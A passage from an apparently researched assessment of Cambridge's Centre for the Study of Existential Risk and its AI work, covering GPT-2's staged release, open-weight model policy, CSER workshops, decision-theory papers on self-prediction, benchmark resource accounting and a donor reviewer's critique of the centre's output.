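EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its policy as "responsible disclosure", because there was no vendor to fix the problem and, at that point, no release date. OpenAI soon addressed the objection about dates by releasing the model in stages. The objection about the vendor still stands, and it applies equally to the passage where Brundage and colleagues cite computer security as a precedent. However, EFF directed its criticism at OpenAI and took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model.

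The delay did produce some evidence. In August 2019, OpenAI reported on a survey of readers by Cornell researchers. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 articles, so the 72% reflects GPT-2 with human help.

Detecting machine-written text proved difficult. OpenAI put the accuracy of existing methods in the low to mid-90s percent and thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. If a website received a million posts a day, 10,000 of them written by software, a detector that was right 95% of the time would catch 9,500 of those but wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag 990.

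By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it knew of no public release of a model that size. Howard was therefore right that others could build it, though many of them held back, as OpenAI had expected. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. This does not show that the delay worked. It also does not show that the full model would have been safe to release in February, because the public had only the smaller versions until November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, describes the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits, and the experiment succeeded by that narrower measure.

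Three of the GPT-2 announcement's seven authors, Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had co-written the 2018 report, and two more of the report's authors commented on drafts of the announcement. Brundage had moved to OpenAI and, according to Howard, was heavily involved in the decision. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) had highlighted risk assessment before publication and selective sharing as possible solutions. But the announcement's text does not name the report, and cites the OpenAI charter as the earlier sign of the organisation's thinking. None of the announcement's authors worked at CSER. The report probably helped shape the decision, but CSER's share of that influence is impossible to isolate.

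### Openness in 2026

Developers now offer most of the strongest models through central access, for commercial reasons as well as security. The main alternative is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, advised against restricting such models for now and recommended monitoring their risks instead, according to Tech Policy Press. Princeton researchers had also found no evidence that open models were riskier than closed ones, Princeton Engineering reported.

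That evidence came from much weaker systems, and the intruders in Britain's 2026 incidents used open models. Attackers have also used closed models, as in the espionage campaign run through Anthropic's coding tool. But Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing and intervene, which no developer can do once someone has downloaded a model.

Restriction also works only for a limited, measurable time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, had found a longer lag in cybersecurity. If the longer lag holds, by about the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. Keeping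 a model closed therefore gives defenders months to prepare, and how much this helps depends on how many organisations repair their systems in that time.

In December 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also withheld research findings. They said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses their work had uncovered and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said that they had told the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. The analogy with confidential disclosure fits this case better than it fitted GPT-2, because engineers can replace a weak cryptographic method. Replacing it may take years, though, and a rival laboratory could find the same weaknesses in the meantime.

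### What governments heard

CSER told its management board in 2018 that its researcher Avin had presented that year's report to the UK Cabinet Office, the Dutch Embassy and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Avin also spoke at a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute workshop on machine learning and nuclear risk. In the following months, he and his colleague Belfield responded to the draft ethics guidelines of the European Union's expert group on AI and drew attention to the report's recommendations.

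These contacts are well documented, but there is little evidence of their effects. CSER told its board that the submission had "helped influence" the final EU guidelines and so affected behaviour across Europe. Its account to the board does not support this claim, because it neither identifies a passage that changed between the draft and the final text nor shows that CSER's advice caused such a change.

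The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* credits CSER with changing international norms on the publication of AI research but does not identify a norm that changed. The best candidate is staged release. OpenAI said that Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington, had explicitly adopted approaches similar to its own. Because these developers were following OpenAI's example, the claim about CSER depends on how much the 2018 report had influenced OpenAI.

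## Other AI workshops and papers, and how outsiders judged them

Besides the February 2017 meeting on malicious use, CSER's researchers led or helped lead six sets of workshops on AI between 2017 and 2019.

| Date | Subject | Leaders | Partners | Related publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, 2018, 2019 | Decision theory and AI | Huw Price, Yang Liu | CFI, Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy | Journal special issue |
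| September 2018 | Nuclear weapons and cybersecurity | Shahar Avin | None listed | None confirmed |
| October 2018 to January 2019 | Epistemic security | Avin | Alan Turing Institute | Report on informed decision-making |
| October 2018 | Generality and intelligence | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, CFI | Paper on measuring generality |
| January 2019 | SafeAI | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Part of the AAAI conference | More than 20 workshop papers |
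| April 2019 | Tools for trust in AI development | Avin and others | None listed | Report on verifiable claims |

The last column pairs workshops with publications on the same subject, usually by some of the same people. In several cases this overlap suggests that the workshop led to the publication, but it does not prove it.

The nuclear workshop covered cyber attacks on nuclear weapons systems and how advances in machine learning might change the danger. CSER told its management board that the workshop might lead to a paper. The epistemic security workshops covered propaganda and information campaigns, continuing the 2018 report's work on political manipulation.

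Avin also ran scenario exercises, in which participants worked through possible futures for AI. According to CSER, he had run more than a dozen by spring 2019, some with staff from leading AI laboratories. He wanted to explore what might happen and to teach participants about the difficulties ahead. It is not known whether the exercises changed anyone's decisions at a laboratory.

### Predicting a choice while making it

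There is good evidence that the decision theory work came from the programme. According to DECISION-AI, the workshop series' website, the series grew out of the Templeton-funded project, and Templeton World Charity Foundation lists two papers by Liu and Price among the grant's results. The interest in decision theory was older, however. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, reported that it had already organised a Cambridge conference on self-prediction with Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

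Liu and Price defend a version of the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. According to the thesis, a person who is deciding whether to do something cannot at the same time have a credence (a degree of belief, such as being 70% confident of rain) that she will do it. Other people can have a credence about what she will do, and she can have one about what she will choose next week.

This seems backwards to Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, because people usually have more evidence about themselves than onlookers do. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) first reply that gaps in belief are common. Suppose a detective was 75% sure that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it through. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, and she has not yet settled on another figure. They argue that deliberation is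 also a kind of updating, so it leaves a similar gap.

That argument assumes that thinking takes time, so it might not apply to an agent that thinks fast enough. Their second argument does not rely on that assumption. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your own mind. Similarly, while a choice is open, "What am I going to do?" becomes "What should I do?" Liu and Price imagine a guesthouse owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is making up his mind, the second question repeats the first. He could study his own habits as an outsider would, but then he would no longer be deciding.

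Hájek also objected that if people have no credences about their own choices, they will lack credences about other things too. If his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, and he has no credence about going, he can have none about her worrying. Liu and Price accept this. The problem is less serious than it looks, because he can still be confident that she will worry *if* he goes, which is what he needs to know to make the decision.

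A pseudonymous reviewer, who assessed AI safety organisations each year for potential donors, raised a simpler objection. If someone had to bet on her own choice, she would switch sides at some odds, and those odds would seem to reveal her credence. Bets are a standard way to measure belief. For example, a person who will pay up to 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains has a credence in rain of about 70%.

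The method does not work for one's own choices, according to *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), also by Liu and Price. Suppose a woman who slightly prefers toast can buy a ticket for 70p that pays £1 if she orders it. She buys the ticket, orders the toast and makes 30p. She would also have paid 95p, because she can make sure that the ticket wins. The price she will pay therefore does not measure how likely she thought she was to order toast.

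In the general case, let *V* be the value she expects from ordering, relative to a value of zero for not ordering. A side bet pays *g* if she orders and *d* if she does not. The best she can get is the larger of *V* + *g* and *d* if she takes the bet, and the larger of *V* and zero if she refuses it. She should take the bet if the first amount is greater than the second. Her credence that she will order does not appear in the calculation.

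This means bets cannot measure her credence, but the philosophers Włodek Rabinowicz and Jim Joyce both reply that she might still have one. On Joyce's account, her confidence that she will choose an option rises as the option looks better, and reaches certainty when she decides. He holds that the belief is justified because it makes itself true. Liu and Price respond that Frank Ramsey, who defined credence through betting, would have called Joyce's "belief" an intention. They conclude that the two sides mostly disagree about words.

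That seems right for Joyce, but less so for some others in the debate. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* describes the thesis as the claim that it is irrational to take predictions of one's own choice into account, which is different from saying that one cannot have them. The philosopher Amanda Askell doubts that using such predictions is always a mistake. Her *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) compares the problem to a result in computing, that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Someone determined to do the opposite of whatever he predicts must either fail to predict his choice correctly or fail to do the opposite.

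Self-prediction could matter for an AI system that can inspect its own code, but Liu and Price do not develop that connection. The AI in their examples is a phone assistant that predicts its owner's choice while he is still making it, which they use to show that the thesis fails if the phone counts as part of the agent. Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) draw a much more general link to AI in their *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"*. They point out that machines increasingly help make decisions about news feeds, sentencing and parole, and that decision theory studies the standards for judging decisions. They also think that a field already shared by philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists is a good place to build a research community for AI.

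There is some evidence that the series built a community. The 2017 speakers included a researcher from Google DeepMind, according to DECISION-AI. CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence III* lists Hájek among the organisers of the 2019 meeting and Joyce among the speakers, so the series also brought in the critics. The two papers offer much less as AI safety research. They clarify what it means to predict one's own choice, but they contain no method that an AI designer could use.

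### What a benchmark score leaves out

The work on measurement was closer to what AI developers do. Researchers usually report progress as a score on a standard test, or benchmark. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) argued that these scores leave out the resources used to achieve them. It listed eight resources that a system may need: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort, computation, network facilities and time. The paper is CSER work from the programme era, but it names no funder, so it has no documented link to the grant.

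Some of these costs occur once and others recur for every user. Early speech recognition systems, for example, needed hours of adjustment for each new speaker. Suppose one system costs $1 million to build and $50 to adapt to each user, while a more general one costs $3 million and needs no adaptation. The first is cheaper up to 40,000 users, and the second beyond that. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show this difference, or the harm to other people, such as customers who lose time when a company replaces its call centre staff with an automated phone menu.

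Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed looking for systems on the Pareto front, meaning those for which no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. They did not think everyone should combine the resources a system uses into a single number, because a large company and a student value computing power differently.

Their main example is DeepMind's series of game-playing programs. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the professional Go player Fan Hui, learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero played better, used less computation and needed no human examples, so AlphaGo Fan is no longer on the front. To compare computation across different chips, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used rough conversion rates, treating one of Google's second-generation AI chips as equal to 36 graphics processors or 180 ordinary processors.

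AlphaZero, a later program, is also off the front, yet Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call it a breakthrough because it mastered chess and shogi as well as Go. Their chart doesn't measure this generality, which is what made AlphaZero important. They also measured human effort crudely, using the playing strength of the people a program learned from, which indicates little about how many hours of human work went into the program.

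They were partly limited by what developers disclosed. Of 20 systems for playing Atari games, they found full information on computation for only three and none on hardware. Others shared their concern about single scores. Many participants at a later workshop distinguished improvement on one metric from meaningful progress on a task, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020).

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggested watching for powerful capabilities that need very few resources, because these would be within reach of malicious people. The $50 break-in during the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 hacking tests is a recent example.

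A second paper, by José Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh, was about safety rather than progress. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), which CSER lists among its publications, set out characteristics that could matter across many types of AI system: how a system works internally, how its surroundings affect it and how it affects them. Safety researchers had tended to study one hazard in one type of system, such as whether people can interrupt a system that learns by trial and error. A designer could use the survey's list to notice a neglected question, but not to determine how dangerous a particular system was.

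### Talk of a race, and the split over time

Stephen Cave, a philosopher who headed CFI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. A developer who thinks a rival is about to win has a reason to cut corners on safety, and a government that thinks the same of another country may treat that country's research as a threat. Each side's response then looks to the other like evidence of a race.

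One reply is that the competition may be real, in which case people need to hear about it. CSER itself warned that groups competing to develop advanced AI first might create ["the destabilising dynamics of an arms race"]. That warning is compatible with the objection if the objection is to urging one's own side to win, not to describing the danger. But the public can easily miss this distinction, since a warning that rivals are cutting corners can also be used to argue for going faster. The April 2019 workshop on trust dealt with the same problem. If developers could check one another's safety claims, they would have less reason to assume that their rivals were cutting corners.

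Ó hÉigeartaigh still held this view in 2025, when he called the supposed race between the United States and China to build superintelligence a dangerous fiction.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) made a related complaint that the debate over AI's effects had split into near-term and long-term camps. According to CSER's summary for its board, they called the divide a mistake and wanted more attention to the connections between the two sets of concerns. For example, a method that shows why a system refused someone a loan might also help people supervise a much more capable system.

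The pseudonymous reviewer took nearly the opposite view in 2018. The reviewer thought that work on bias, unemployment and self-driving cars was generally not worth a safety donor's money unless it bore directly on the safety of general AI. Some of what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted could meet that condition. It is still disputed how often work on present problems helps make general AI safe, and examples like the loan decision show only that it could.

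### The reviewer's verdict and CSER's reply

The same reviewer judged CSER mainly by comparing its papers with its budget. An earlier review had criticised the centre for producing no online research over several years. In 2017 the reviewer found a few AI papers, mostly on decision theory, and complained that two of Liu's other papers did not mention CSER as a funder or affiliation. The reviewer put CSER's annual budget at about $750,000, with a bit less than half going to AI. That would be at most $375,000, about a fifth of what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent that year.

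The budget figure was a rough estimate. The Templeton grant alone averaged more than that each year, so either the estimate was low or CSER was spending the grant more slowly than the average suggests, which would fit its late hiring.

The reviewer was wary of giving any organisation credit for workshops, because outsiders could not easily judge them. Ideally a workshop would lead to papers, which a reviewer could judge. This is a reasonable rule for a donor, but it counts against a centre whose main activity is bringing people together.

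By 2018 the reviewer was somewhat more positive. CSER had published more than in previous years, and the earlier shortage might have been due to timing. The reviewer still worried that an eclectic choice of topics would make the centre less effective, and thought outreach to government was hard to evaluate. The reviewer considered the 2018 report a good introduction to many threats, but because it hardly covered existential risks, thought its main value for that field was in building credibility.

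Ó hÉigeartaigh replied publicly that most of CSER's researchers had started in mid-2016, and that most of their first papers had then gone to peer-reviewed journals, which are slow to publish. He expected 2018 to be a better guide to the centre's normal output, and output to be higher in 2019. He also listed 14 publications from the period that were missing from the 2018 review.

The list of 14 missing papers is a better answer to the general complaint about output than to the one about AI. Only two are clearly about AI, the paper on neglected dimensions and another on mapping kinds of intelligence. Two more concern the evolution of brains and behaviour, and most of the rest cover subjects such as waterbirds, farming, disaster law and biosecurity. For a donor interested only in AI, the missing papers mattered less than their number suggests.

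A count of papers also leaves out work that CSER never meant to publish in journals, such as the briefings Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned for the House of Lords on the future effects of AI and on AI safety. Other researchers published more than 20 papers through the SafeAI workshop, which would not appear as CSER's output even if the workshop had prompted them. CSER said it had encouraged leading researchers to write about safety, but some of those papers would probably have existed anyway.

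Publication counts can also overstate a centre's contribution. Most of the 2018 report's authors worked elsewhere, yet the report adds one publication to CSER's list, just as a paper written entirely in Cambridge would. The counts also depend on when they are made. The decision theory workshops began in 2017, but the editorial for their special issue appeared in 2021, long after both reviews.
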